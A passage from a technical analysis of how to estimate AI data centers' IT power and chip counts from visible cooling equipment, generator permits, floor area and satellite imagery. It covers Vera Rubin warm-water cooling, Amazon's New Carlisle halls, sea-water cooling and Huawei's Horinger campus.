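
In Masanet's example, a dry cooler supplies 45 °C liquid directly to the chips. It can do this until the outdoor air reaches 40 °C, because the liquid must stay at least 5 °C warmer than the air. Trane puts a heat exchanger between the dry cooler and the chips, so the building's water must be at 41 °C, and the same 5 °C gap lowers the limit to 36 °C. In hotter air, the dry coolers can still remove part of the heat, which Trane calls hybrid cooling. Trane bypasses the dry coolers' free-cooling circuit only when the outdoor air is hotter than the returning water.

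| | Trane's design | Vera Rubin at its upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid to and from the chips | 30 °C and 40 °C | 45 °C and 55 °C |
| Building water, cold and hot | 26 °C and 36 °C | 41 °C and 51 °C |
| Dry coolers suffice alone up to | 21 °C | 36 °C |
| Dry coolers still help up to | 36 °C | 51 °C |

These limits are approximate, and the design's second heat exchanger, between the dry coolers and the building's water, would lower them further. They also depend on how many dry coolers the company buys and how heavily the servers are used, as Trane (2026) notes in a guide to saving water. A larger set of coolers brings the water closer to the air temperature. An unusually long row of dry coolers could therefore mean that the site has many servers, or that the company bought extra coolers to avoid buying chillers.

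Say a Vera Rubin site has a 40 °C afternoon. Its dry coolers can cool the building's water from 51 °C to 45 °C, and chillers must cool it the remaining 4 °C, to 41 °C, so they handle only 40% of the heat. A company that commits to warm water could therefore install much smaller chillers than an ordinary site needs, but one that wants the option of colder water needs a full set. Trane's design has chillers for the whole load.

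### Power freed for the chips

Turning off the compressors leaves more electricity for the servers. The next table starts with 100 MW of IT power and 10 MW of electrical losses. As at Abilene, air-cooled chillers provide four units of cooling per unit of electricity. The table assumes that the indoor chillers' electricity use equals the 15% of extra heat in Trane's design. Supermicro lists a maximum draw of 19 kW for its dry cooler, about 2% of the heat if a unit rejects 1 MW. The figures leave out pumps and lighting.

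| Cooling | Power for cooling | Total facility power | IT power from a 140 MW supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chillers | 27.5 MW | 137.5 MW | 102 MW |
| Indoor chillers and dry coolers | 19 MW | 129 MW | 109 MW |
| Dry coolers alone | 2 MW | 112 MW | 125 MW |

The same grid connection supports about 23% more IT power with dry coolers alone than with air-cooled chillers. Warmer water also saves power at sites that keep their chillers. Trane's *High-Efficiency Cooling for the 1GW AI Factory*, which describes a version of the company's design with air-cooled chillers, calculates that raising the water for the liquid-cooled load from 22 °C to 26 °C would free 35 MW at a 1 GW site.

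The full gain depends on the hottest hour of the year. Ali Heydari, Nvidia's director of data center cooling, says in the company's article that sites in some climates might need chillers for perhaps 1% of the year. That is only about 88 hours, but the power supply has to carry the compressors then unless the operator slows the servers or brings in backup power. A site that runs chillers only on hot days can therefore have a much lower yearly average PUE than one that always runs them, but nearly the same peak PUE.

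In the table, a dry-cooler site without compressors has a peak PUE of about 1.12. An analyst who assumes 1.4 for such a site will underestimate IT power when calculating it from a known grid connection, and overestimate total facility power when calculating it from IT power.

### Whether data centers will give up chillers

The reasons to do without chillers are mainly economic. Chillers cost money, need maintenance and take a long time to deliver. Haddon reports that DCX's Maciek Szadkowski estimates that allowing water at 45 °C instead of 35 °C could cut spending on heat-rejection equipment by a third in a moderate climate such as northern Virginia's. If the number of units fell by the same proportion, an analyst who kept using the old ratio of units to megawatts would estimate only two-thirds of the true IT power.

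ASHRAE says that warm water makes designs without chillers possible and moves heat rejection to dry coolers. The operator Verne told Haddon that it has already run data centers in the Nordic countries without chillers for some time, even with air-cooled servers. But the cold climate there made this practical before Vera Rubin existed, so Verne's experience is weak evidence of what companies will do in Texas or Arizona.

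Most of the engineers and operators in Haddon's article expect chillers to remain. Eric Williams of Compass Datacenters, which builds sites for very large cloud companies, says customers often choose lower temperatures to keep performance consistent and reduce risk. Compass designs for 80% liquid and 20% air cooling, and Williams hasn't yet seen consistent demand for hotter water. A building may also have to serve another company's chips, which may not tolerate 45 °C. Uptime Institute's *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers — but data centers do* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title between the racks and the building.

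Many of these people sell cooling equipment or design buildings around it, and Nvidia has an interest in making its systems look cheap to cool. But the two sides are closer than their headlines. Rich Whitmore, who runs the cooling company Motivair, told Haddon that Nvidia had described "an ideal state". In Nvidia's article, he says that a site in the right location doesn't need refrigeration. Both statements can be true, because the second applies only to a well-designed site in a cool enough place.

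Nvidia's campus design is the best evidence that data centers will keep using chillers for now. Nvidia's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview*, based on a guide from August 2026, places chillers in a utility building at each end of the data center and dry coolers outdoors nearby. The chillers feed separate loops for the liquid-cooled and air-cooled equipment. An analyst looking from above would see the dry coolers and could easily conclude that the site had no chillers.

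Daikin's November 2026 design follows the same pattern for 60 MW of IT power. In suitable climates, dry coolers do the cooling for most of the year, and chillers of up to 10 MW help on the hottest days. Climate Control News reports that Daikin expects its dry cooler and coolant distribution unit to be available in the second half of 2027, so complete systems are at least several months away. Contracting Business' *Johnson Controls Highlights Data Center Cooling Innovations at AHR 2026* (2026) describes a planned 10 MW chiller that also releases heat through dry coolers. Chiller manufacturers are thus adapting their machines to warm water and moving some of them indoors, where satellites can't see them.

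Large sites already in operation also combine the two kinds of equipment. Microsoft's Fairwater has an indoor chiller plant behind its large fans, and xAI's Colossus 2 has both air-cooled chillers and dry coolers. Neither was built around Vera Rubin, which Nvidia planned to sell through its partners from the second half of 2026, so neither shows what the first sites designed for it will look like. Nvidia's June article names no large Vera Rubin site that runs on dry coolers alone.

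### Estimating a site whose chips are unknown

Knowing the chips would be of limited help, because the same racks can have very different equipment outside. Schneider Electric has published two designs for an identical 7,536 kW load of GB300 racks. *7,536 kW, Tier III, IEC, Chilled Water, Liquid-cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB300)* uses high-temperature chillers, while *7,536 kW, Tier III, ANSI, Chilled Water, Liquid-cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB300)* uses fluid coolers that can evaporate some water to boost their capacity in hot weather. The company had already paired such coolers with GB200 racks in September 2025, in *7392 kW, Tier III, ANSI, Chilled Water, Liquid-Cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB200)*. For Vera Rubin, Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* includes 1 MW cooling towers.

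Most of the published Vera Rubin designs have chillers indoors, so an analyst can reasonably start by assuming that a site with dry coolers has them too. The analyst can then assume that liquid enters the dry coolers at about 50 °C (range 45–55 °C). For the 66 units in the earlier example, this gives about 75 MW of IT power on a 35 °C day (range 50–100 MW). An analyst who needs an upper limit should use 55 °C.

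This uncertainty matters more in hot climates. If the hottest expected day is 25 °C, the liquid is 20–30 °C hotter than the air, and the highest estimate is only 1.5 times the lowest. At 35 °C the highest estimate is twice the lowest, and at the 40 °C that Trane assumes for Albuquerque it is three times the lowest. The coolant temperature is therefore most worth finding for sites in hot places. It isn't visible in an ordinary photograph, so the most likely sources are equipment suppliers' project descriptions and engineering drawings submitted with permits.

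To estimate total facility power, an analyst should keep the usual peak PUE of 1.2 or 1.4 unless there is evidence, beyond the absence of chillers in a satellite image, that the site has no compressors. For example, electrical plans that list fans and pumps but no chillers would justify a lower value of about 1.12.

### Old chillers and new racks

A company can also install Vera Rubin racks in a hall that already has chillers. The racks accept liquid colder than 45 °C, so the existing cooling plant can serve them with no change to the equipment outdoors. An analyst who recounted the chillers would get the same number of megawatts as before, which would still be a reasonable estimate of the limit on IT power.

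After the replacement, the hall would hold about half as many chips. Supermicro sizes its Vera Rubin design for 227 kW per rack, compared with about 120 kW for a GB200 rack, and both racks hold 72 chips. With 100 MW for its racks, the hall could power about 60,000 GB200 chips or 32,000 Vera Rubin chips. An analyst who didn't know about the replacement would estimate nearly twice as many chips as the hall contained, but could still underestimate its computing capacity because the new chips are more powerful.

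The company might also use the racks' tolerance of warm water to get more cooling from the same chillers. If warmer water lets the refrigerant R-134a boil at 20 °C instead of 10 °C, its vapor is about 37% denser, so a compressor that moves the same volume carries about 37% more refrigerant. The gain in cooling is likely to be smaller, because the motor and condenser coils may not be able to handle that much refrigerant. Some chillers also can't work with such warm water. Trane, for example, limits the building water for its air-cooled model to about 30 °C. Still, a power estimate based on the number of chillers and the old water temperature could be noticeably too low.

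When a company adds dry coolers beside its old chillers, an analyst may count the same capacity twice. Suppose a hall with 132 MW of chillers gains 132 MW of dry coolers. The combined 264 MW would suggest 200 MW of IT power. But the company may have added the dry coolers only to save electricity and kept the chillers for hot days, and the hall would then still have 100 MW of IT power. A larger substation or a new building in the same series of images would make 200 MW more plausible. Without either, the analyst should assume the dry coolers only take over part of the chillers' work.

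## Amazon's halls and sea-water cooling: sites with few or no units to count

Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI leaves these buildings out of its cooling model because too little of the cooling system is visible from overhead. However, it reports that they can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, the AI processors Amazon designs. A site made up of these buildings in New Carlisle, Indiana, ranks second by IT power among the AI data centers Epoch AI tracks, at 1,037 MW.

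Some sites reject their heat without any separate machine outdoors. In an Amazon building, the heat leaves in the same air that cooled the servers, and at some coastal sites it leaves in sea water through a pipe. A site with indoor chillers, such as Fairwater, still needs towers or dry coolers outside. When Epoch AI launched its database, it wrote that the massive chillers of large sites are hard to hide, which is true where a site needs chillers.

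### Outside air through the hall

Amazon says that about 90% of the time, its data centers draw in outside air, pass it over the servers and blow it out again. When it is hotter than roughly 85 °F (29 °C) outdoors, the incoming air first passes through a water-soaked material, where evaporation cools it by five to ten degrees (presumably Fahrenheit). This material can sit inside the air intake, so no cooling tower is needed. Amazon avoids chillers because they typically use 25–35% more electricity, often when the grid is under the most strain.

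The share of the year when a site uses no cooling water depends on the climate. A brochure from Amazon (2026) gives 91% for Madison County, Mississippi, and another (Amazon, 2026) gives about 97% for a planned site in Adams County, Ohio. The New Carlisle buildings use no cooling water from October to March, according to AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud division.

The air enters through louvers in the walls, which are barely visible from directly above. It probably leaves through the roof, since Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* mentions "roof chimneys" among the parts that looked complete before a building opened.

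An analyst could try to estimate power from the size of these openings. Each of the first 16 buildings at New Carlisle has about 57 MW of IT power by Epoch AI's estimate, or 63 MW of heat with the usual 10% for electrical losses. If the air warms by 12 °C on its way through, the building needs

63,000 kW ÷ (1.17 kJ per m³ per °C × 12 °C) = about 4,500 cubic meters of air per second.

At 5 meters per second, that much air would need 900 square meters of openings. But an image shows neither the speed of the air nor its temperature. If the speed could be anywhere from 2.5 to 7.5 meters per second and the temperature rise anywhere from 10 to 20 °C, the same openings could carry between 26 and 158 MW of heat. This sixfold range is much wider than the range for a chiller or a tower.

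Some Amazon buildings may have more equipment outside than the company's description suggests. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site*, on a campus in Mississippi, notes that "generators and chillers" were still being installed at five buildings in March 2025. The word "chillers" may be used loosely, as it was in the drone surveys of Abilene. Epoch AI lists the cooling type as unknown at both the Mississippi campus and New Carlisle, although its text on New Carlisle describes direct air cooling.

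### How Epoch AI reached 1,037 MW

Epoch AI counts finished buildings instead of cooling units and assigns a power figure to each building. The table divides the steps in Epoch AI's New Carlisle timeline by the number of buildings.

| Buildings | Start of operation | IT power added | IT power per building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | June 2025 | 398 MW | 57 MW |
| 8–11 | December 2025 | 228 MW | 57 MW |
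| 12–16 | March 2026 | 284 MW | 57 MW |
| 17–18 | October 2026 | 127 MW | 64 MW |
| 19–32 | March 2028 (projected) | 888 MW | 63 MW |

The five operating buildings in Mississippi also come to 57 MW each. The group recognized that campus in satellite images because its buildings looked like the ones in Indiana.

The power figures come mainly from backup generators. The Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Notice of Decision* (2025) approved 234 diesel generators of 2,750 kW each for one New Carlisle campus, plus nine smaller "house" generators. Nine house generators suggest nine buildings, with 26 large generators apiece. If one of the 26 is a spare and the peak PUE is 1.2, the IT power of a building is

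25 × 2.75 MW ÷ 1.2 = 57.3 MW,

which is almost exactly Epoch AI's figure. Other assumptions would be just as reasonable. With five spares, the result is 48 MW. With one spare and a peak PUE of 1.1, which is plausible for a building without compressors, it is 62.5 MW.

The permit also supports Amazon's account of its cooling. The permit's equipment list includes items as minor as fuel tanks and paved roads but no cooling towers, while a permit for a data center in Fort Wayne, Indiana, lists 64. Amazon's site could still have chillers or dry coolers, because an air permit doesn't have to list them.

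The number of chips is a more independent check. In October 2025, the chief executive of AWS said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, and Epoch AI matched them to Buildings 1–7. Outside analysts put the chip's power at around 500 W. Multiplying the chips' total power by 1.74, Epoch AI's factor for the rest of the IT equipment, gives 435 MW, 9% more than the 398 MW in the timeline. The chip estimate starts from a company's statement and the timeline estimate from a regulator's list of engines, so their agreement is better evidence than the agreement among the company figures at Abilene.

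Water use is a much poorer guide. AWS withdrew about 91.7 million liters in Indiana in 2025. Dividing that by Amazon's worldwide average of 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour gives 764 GWh, or an average of 167 MW from late June, when the first seven buildings opened, to the end of the year. At 60–80% of capacity, those buildings would have averaged 240–320 MW. The water-based estimate is probably low because the site used no cooling water in the last three months of the year.

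Generator counts also have weaknesses. Amazon told a local television station that it had applied for 911 generators across its two New Carlisle campuses, according to ABC57's *The Real Story*. If nearly all of them are 2.75 MW machines, they total about 2.5 GW, which fits the 2.3 GW of total facility power that Epoch AI infers for the finished site. Amazon also installed two generators that its permit didn't cover, which it blamed on an administrative error, but two machines among hundreds barely change the estimate. The error would be larger if Amazon began to install less backup power than its buildings need at their peak. The generator method would then give too low a figure, and there would be no full set of cooling units to check it against.

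The dates are also less certain without visible cooling equipment. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI assumes that an Amazon building starts operating five months after its roof is complete. It first projected that Buildings 17 and 18 would start on June 21, 2026, but moved the date to October after a June 3 image showed generators and cooling equipment still under construction. The timeline lists no high-resolution image after June, so 127 MW of the 1,037 MW depends on a rule that had just been wrong by about four months.

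### Estimates from floor area

An analyst with no permit to consult can still estimate power from the building's floor area. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) covers 403 large sites that operated between May 2024 and April 2025. Total facility power averaged 39.9 MW per site and about 1.6 kW per square meter of floor. The median per square meter was nearly the same in hot and cold climates (1.5 to 1.6 kW), so the analyst doesn't need to know the cooling type.

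The team trained a model on floor area, climate and grid region to estimate the missing capacities of six of the sites. It tested the model on withheld sites whose capacity was known.

| Sites withheld from training | Share of variation explained (R²) | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| One random 15% | 81% | 8.1 MW |
| Random 15%, repeated | 49% | 10.4 MW |
| Entire states | 61% | 11.8 MW |
| Entire climate categories | 28% | 13.5 MW |

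Guidi and colleagues treat the first row only as an illustration and the last row as the best guide to sites in unfamiliar places. An average error of 13.5 MW is about a third of an average site's power.

New Carlisle shows a larger problem. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* gives 6.9 million square feet for a planned 30 buildings, or about 21,400 square meters each. At 1,600 W per square meter, each building would have

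21,400 m² × 1.6 kW per m² = 34 MW of total facility power.

Epoch AI's figure of 57 MW of IT power corresponds to 68 MW of total power, twice the estimate from floor area. The same article reports that the first seven buildings consume about 525 MW, or 75 MW each. Even the upper-quartile power density of the 403 sites, 2.14 kW per square meter, gives only 46 MW per building.

The most likely reason is that the sample is mostly ordinary cloud data centers. Guidi and colleagues could not separate AI sites from the rest, and warn that newer AI buildings can draw much more power per square meter. An analyst could instead apply New Carlisle's own density, 3.2 kW per square meter, to other Amazon buildings with the same design and similar chips. This is equivalent to counting standard buildings, as Epoch AI does, so an error in the standard figure would affect the estimate for every Amazon site.

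### Whether denser chips will end the design

Epoch AI expects Amazon's standard building to become less viable as chips and racks use more power. So far, Amazon's own chips have made air cooling easier. Dividing 398 MW by 500,000 chips gives about 0.8 kW of IT power per chip, compared with 2.09 kW for an Nvidia GB200 chip.

Direct liquid cooling doesn't necessarily change what an analyst sees from above. Amazon's In-Row Heat Exchanger, introduced in July 2025, serves liquid-cooled Nvidia racks and also fits into existing halls. Liquid carries heat from the chips to coils at the end of the row, and fans blow the hall's air across them. The heat then leaves the building with the rest of the air.

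With such a system, the density of a single rack matters less than the total heat from the building. If a building's IT power doubled, it would need either twice as much air or air that warmed twice as much. Moving twice as much air through the same openings would take about eight times the fan power. Letting the air warm by 24 °C instead of 12 °C would avoid that increase, but on a 29 °C day the air would leave at 53 °C, which is acceptable only if most of the chips have liquid cooling. Amazon could also spread its racks over more floor space. New Carlisle's power per unit area is already not far below that of Fairwater, a liquid-cooled site. Fairwater's 443 MW of total facility power comes to 4.0 kW per square meter of roof, a quarter more than New Carlisle's 3.2 kW per square meter of floor.

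The newest buildings give Epoch AI's expectation some support. Buildings 17 and 18 have about 12% more IT power than the earlier ones, and the group's notes mention cooling units next to them. But in 2026 Amazon still planned to cool its Ohio site with outside air for nearly the whole year. Construction Reporter's *Giant Project Blue Project in Arizona Moving Forward* reports that a change in cooling technology apparently led Amazon to withdraw from a campus near Tucson. Amazon seems to be keeping the design and adding outdoor equipment where it needs it.

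Where a building also blows outside air through its halls, the cooling units beside it handle only part of the heat. A count like the one at Colossus 2 would then set too low a limit on the building's power, and an analyst could wrongly reject a company's true figure.

### Heat sent to the sea

Google's data center in Hamina, Finland, occupies a former paper mill that the company bought in 2009. Pumps bring in water from the Gulf of Finland through the mill's old tunnel. The water absorbs the servers' heat in heat exchangers, and Google then mixes it with more sea water so that it returns only slightly warmer.

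Google doesn't publish the site's power, but its spending allows a rough estimate. In May 2024, it announced a further €1 billion for expansion. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utilities. At those rates, the money would pay for about 30 MW including servers and networks, or about 90 MW without them. These rates are for AI equipment, so they may not apply to a site that also runs ordinary services.

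The flow of water follows from the heat and the temperature rise. Warming a cubic meter of water by 1 °C takes about 4.18 MJ, so 100 MW of heat and a rise of 5 °C require

100 MW ÷ (4.18 MJ per m³ per °C × 5 °C) = 4.8 cubic meters per second.

A smaller temperature rise needs more water. The last column of the table assumes that the water moves through a single pipe at 2 meters per second.

| Temperature rise | Flow for 100 MW | Pipe diameter |
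|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 12 m³/s | 2.8 m |
| 5 °C | 4.8 m³/s | 1.7 m |
| 10 °C | 2.4 m³/s | 1.2 m |

Pipes of this size are easy to bury. An image might show a pump house near the shore, screens at the intake and a structure where the water returns, but you can't tell the flow from any of them. These structures may also be much older than the data center. For example, the developer Start Campus plans to cool its site in Sines, Portugal, with sea water drawn through the intake of a closed coal plant. Epoch AI projects that this modern AI site will have about 470,000 H100-equivalents by September 2027, so sea-water cooling isn't limited to older cloud sites like Hamina.

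The warm water may show in a thermal image. A water surface loses very roughly an extra 40 W per square meter for each degree it is warmed. To shed 100 MW, a patch warmed by 1 °C would have to cover about 2.5 square kilometers, or about 250 pixels in Landsat's 100-meter thermal images. A patch that size is detectable in calm water. Currents and a deep outfall can spread the heat until the difference is too small to measure, and a nearby power station or factory could produce the same patch. Mixing in more sea water, as at Hamina, lowers the temperature but doesn't reduce the total heat. In a freezing winter, the outfall might also keep an area of water free of ice, which would show in an ordinary photograph.

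Discharge permits are likely to be more useful than images. Regulators commonly limit the flow and temperature of returned water, because warm water can harm marine life. Multiplying the permitted flow by the permitted temperature rise gives the most heat the site may release. Unlike the conversion for Omaha, this calculation doesn't assume a temperature change, but the site might operate far below its limits.

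### Data centers under water

China's undersea data centers put the servers themselves on the seabed. The company Highlander has installed sealed steel modules off Hainan, in southern China, at a depth of about 35 meters. The first weighs about 1,300 tonnes. A similar project off Shanghai has a planned capacity of 24 MW, with a first stage of 2.3 MW. The surrounding water carries the heat away, so there is no intake, outfall or cooling unit on land.

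These projects are too small to hide a major AI site. The whole Shanghai project would have less than half the power of one Amazon building at New Carlisle, and it would take more than 40 such projects to match the entire campus. Building them requires ships and cranes, and the modules need cables for power and data. An analyst is more likely to notice that work than the heat, because a 24 MW project would warm only 1.1 cubic meters of seawater per second by 5 °C, and a tidal current would quickly dilute it.

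### Heat sold to a town

Some operators sell their heat to a district heating network, which pipes hot water to buildings. In winter, the network can take much of the heat that the outdoor cooling units would otherwise remove. In summer, the buildings need little heat except for hot water, but the servers produce as much as ever. Unless another customer takes the heat all year, the data center still needs enough towers, chillers or dry coolers for its full load, so an analyst can count them. If the fans are still in January, the servers may be running and sending their heat to the network.

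Hamina is an exception because it can use seawater for cooling in summer. Google and the local energy company announced in 2024 that heat from the site would supply 80% of the local heating network's yearly demand. Neither seawater cooling nor supplying heat to the network requires a row of fans.

### Huawei's stacked design

In September 2026, Huawei presented what it calls the first "3D" data center. According to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the world's first 3D data center* (2026), the design stacks cooling, IT equipment, power and backup power in separate layers instead of placing them side by side. Huawei's cloud division is building such data centers in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia and Anhui. Li (2026), in *Huawei's 3D data center redesign targets the next AI compute density wall*, writes that Huawei intends the design for dense AI clusters and gigawatt-scale sites.

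The cooling has a layer to itself, but TechNode doesn't report which layer is on top. If the cooling layer contains towers or dry coolers, it needs a lot of outside air, and the roof is the simplest place for it. The fans there would be as easy to count as on any other building. If the layer contains only chillers and pumps, it could be lower down, but the heat would still have to leave through equipment on the roof or nearby. The hardest case would be a middle layer with open sides, where fans could blow air out horizontally beneath another floor.

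Huawei's other designs make it more likely that cooling equipment would be visible. A Huawei design manual for smaller prefabricated data centers (1.74 to 7.15 MW) includes a cooling tower beside the data hall. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* identifies cooling towers with fans visible from above at Huawei's existing site in Inner Mongolia.

A roof also has enough room for the cooling towers. A 100 MW hall with indoor chillers needs roughly 150 MW of tower capacity, which would cover about 1,200 square meters by the formula for Manhattan's towers. That is a small part of a roof the size of one at New Carlisle.

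Stacking would be a bigger problem for estimates based on a building's footprint. If all four layers have the same area and a conventional site would put them side by side, the stacked version has four times as much IT power per square meter of land. An analyst who multiplied the roof area by a conventional site's power density would estimate a quarter of the true power.

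## Huawei Horinger: from rooftop towers to a count of AI chips in China

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, has a data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with rooftop cooling towers and chillers that are visible in satellite images. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used this equipment to estimate that the AI chips running there are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

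### Four buildings in two zones

The campus has three zones, called West, South and North, with nearly identical three-story buildings. An image from August 18, 2026, shows many cooling towers and air-cooled chillers on the roofs of two South buildings. One North building has only three towers and several small chillers, and the analysts could see no cooling equipment on the building next to it. The equipment in both zones had stayed the same for at least six months, so the North buildings probably didn't have less equipment just because some hadn't been delivered yet. Cottier and Bye judged the North buildings unlikely to house powerful AI chips and left the zone out.

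That left four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, two in the South and two in the West. Epoch AI's cooling model gives them a combined 286 MW of IT power capacity. The group's database entry, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, lists only 216 MW for the same buildings, because it allows for empty racks. A reported 76% of racks in the Horinger New Area, the district around the campus, are in use:

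286 MW × 0.76 = 217 MW.

The table lists the buildings in the order they started. The capacities are back-calculated from Epoch AI's figures for each building, so they don't add up exactly.

| Building | Start of operation | Capacity | IT power after allowing for empty racks | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | By June 2025 | 56 MW | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 (South) | By May 2026 | 60 MW | 45 MW | 22,000 |
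| 5 (South) | By August 2026 | 110 MW | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 (West) | December 2026 (projected) | 61 MW | 46 MW | 23,000 |
| All four | | 286 MW | 216 MW | 104,000 |

The first three buildings make up the 170 MW that Epoch AI considers operational. All four buildings look much the same apart from their cooling, but Building 5 has nearly twice the capacity of any of the others. Counting standard buildings, as Epoch AI does for Amazon, would therefore have given a poor estimate here.

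Allowing for empty racks is reasonable, but the 76% is a district-wide average that counts racks instead of megawatts. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes high vacancy in China's data centers alongside a shortage of AI capacity. If that is true in Horinger, the AI buildings could be fuller than average, though a newly opened building could be much emptier.

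The occupancy rate accounts for chips that aren't there. Epoch AI also considers it typical for actual power use to be 60–80% of capacity, because some chips are idle or under maintenance. If both adjustments apply, the three operating buildings use an average of about 100–140 MW.

### Vapor above the towers

Epoch AI checked ordinary satellite images for signs that each building was running. An image from March 5, 2026 shows what appears to be condensed water vapor above some of Building 1's cooling towers.

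Vapor becomes visible when warm, moist air from a tower mixes with cold air. Suppose a tower blows out saturated air at 20 °C, with 17.3 g of vapor per cubic meter, on a day when the outdoor air is at −5 °C and contains 1.7 g. An equal mixture is at about 7.5 °C and contains 9.5 g. Air at that temperature can hold only 8.0 g, so about 1.5 g condenses into droplets.

On a dry summer afternoon, the same tower might blow air at 28 °C into outdoor air at 30 °C and 30% relative humidity. The mixture would contain about 18 g of vapor per cubic meter but could hold nearly 29 g, so no plume would form even at full load. The absence of a plume in a summer image is therefore very weak evidence that a building is idle.

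A plume is good evidence of heat, because when a tower circulates unheated water, evaporation cools the outgoing air to the wet-bulb temperature, and that air forms no droplets when it mixes with the outdoor air. But the heat doesn't have to come from servers. Engineers often test a new cooling system with large electric heaters before the servers arrive, and a basin heater in an idle tower may produce a little steam in freezing weather.

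The size of a plume depends on the weather as well as the load, so it is a poor guide to how many megawatts a building is using. Epoch AI's *Google Lancaster* treats visible steam as "clear evidence" that two Google buildings were operating. The steam supports that conclusion, but it is little evidence of whether the buildings were using the 137 MW that Epoch AI lists or a fraction of it.

Comparing buildings on the same day removes much of the uncertainty about the weather. When vapor appeared above Building 1, Epoch AI saw none above Building 4, which also had cooling towers. The air was presumably cold enough for a plume at both, so the lack of one at Building 4 suggested that its towers were releasing little heat. A crane still stood over Building 4, and Epoch AI concluded that the building was not yet operating at full capacity.

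### Colored ghosts of moving fans

The other sign, which works in warm weather, is the colored copies that moving fan blades leave in some satellite images. Cottier and Bye call these copies "ghosts". Many imaging satellites record each color with a separate row of detectors, and the rows pass over the same spot a fraction of a second apart. When software lines up the colors, a stationary roof looks normal, but a moving fan blade appears in a different place in each color. Passing cars and aircraft leave similar copies.

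A fan that makes two turns per second rotates by 72° in a tenth of a second. If it has six identical blades, 60° apart, each blade ends up 12° past where its neighbor was, and the colors no longer match. But if the fan turned by exactly 60° in that time, the blades would line up again and the fan would look still. Many fans running at different speeds are unlikely to all do this at once, but operators often run a whole row at the same speed, so the whole row could look still.

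The method also needs large fans. Commercial satellites usually record color less sharply than brightness, and an image with 30 cm pixels typically takes its color from pixels about 1.2 meters wide. The tower fans at Google Omaha are 5.5 meters across, so each spans four or five color pixels. A chiller fan one meter wide is smaller than a single color pixel, so its ghosts would be hard to see even if it were running.

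Epoch AI found ghosts above some of the fans on Building 1 in June 2025, Building 4 in May 2026 and Building 5 in August 2026. The ghosts are strong evidence that those fans were turning, but weaker evidence that the servers were running, because an installer may have been testing the fans or wind may have been turning idle ones. The number of moving fans is also a poor measure of load, because an operator can save electricity by running more fans at lower speed. In winter, a tower may reject enough heat with its fans off, so a building with still fans isn't necessarily idle.

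Other evidence besides the ghosts suggests that Building 4 was operating. The crane had gone by May, and cars were parked between the building and its backup generators. For Building 5, Epoch AI cites only the finished structure and the ghosts. This is the weakest evidence for any of the three operating buildings, and it matters most because Building 5 accounts for nearly half of the site's estimated computing capacity. If Building 5's fans were only being tested on August 18, the site's operating total that day was 87 MW and 41,000 H100-equivalents. The building is more likely to have started by the November study, almost three months later.

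Building 2 had shown no signs of operation. According to a local government announcement, it completed a "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI added three months for installing servers to project a start date of December 22.

### From megawatts to chips

To convert power to a number of chips, Epoch AI first had to estimate which chips each building contains. It assumed that Huawei installs chips about four months after their sale, then used estimates of Huawei's sales over time. By this estimate, Building 1 contains mostly Ascend 910C chips with some of the older 910B, and the other buildings contain only the 910C.

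The number of chips then follows from

chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × 1.74),

where 1.74 is the factor used earlier for the rest of the IT equipment. The three operating buildings come to about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips. Dividing 170 MW by this total gives 1.5 kW of IT power per chip.

The 1.74 factor comes from Nvidia's GB200 racks, and Huawei's systems may need a different one. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips to make up for each chip's lower performance. Connecting so many chips takes a lot of networking equipment, which also uses power.

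Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers another site in Inner Mongolia, where the group also assumes the chips are 910Cs. It converts 221 MW into 123,000 H100-equivalents, or about 557 per megawatt, compared with about 489 for the Horinger buildings that have only 910Cs. The two figures differ by 14% even though both assume the same chip, and that is before any error in the cooling count.

The last step is to compare the chips' performance with that of an H100. Cottier and Bye use Huawei's disclosures to put the 910C at 0.76 H100-equivalents, so

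105,000 × 0.76 = 79,800,

and the older chips bring the total to about 81,000. SemiAnalysis gives a CloudMatrix system 300 petaFLOP/s (300 million billion operations per second) in a 16-bit number format. That is 0.78 petaFLOP/s per chip, or 0.79 times the H100's speed in the same format, which agrees well with 0.76.

Epoch AI's 8-bit measure treats integers and floating-point numbers alike, but the group believes that most of the largest training runs use 8-bit floating point, which the 910C doesn't support in hardware. If the chips had to do this work in 16 bits while an H100 did it in 8, each would be equal to about 0.39 H100s, and the whole site to about 41,000. The figure of 81,000 is reasonable for work in 16-bit formats or 8-bit integers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which uses the same measure for the whole country, also cautions against relying on operations per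 second alone. Memory speed and the links between chips can matter as much when a model is answering users.

Converting power to computing capacity greatly changes how Horinger compares with other sites. Colossus 2, which Epoch AI put at 946 MW when the study appeared, had about 5.6 times Horinger's IT power but 14 times its computing capacity. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from the greater efficiency of Nvidia's chips, which can't be determined by counting cooling equipment.

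### The sources of the wide interval

The top of the 90% interval is almost four times the bottom. The next table changes one assumption at a time. The row for newer chips uses Epoch AI's projection for Building 6, which is under construction. In that projection, the Ascend 950DT gives only about 274 H100-equivalents per megawatt because each chip has lower peak performance than a 910C and needs more power.

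| Change in assumptions | Operating H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| None | 81,000 |
| Cooling estimate wrong by a factor of 1.4 | 58,000–113,000 |
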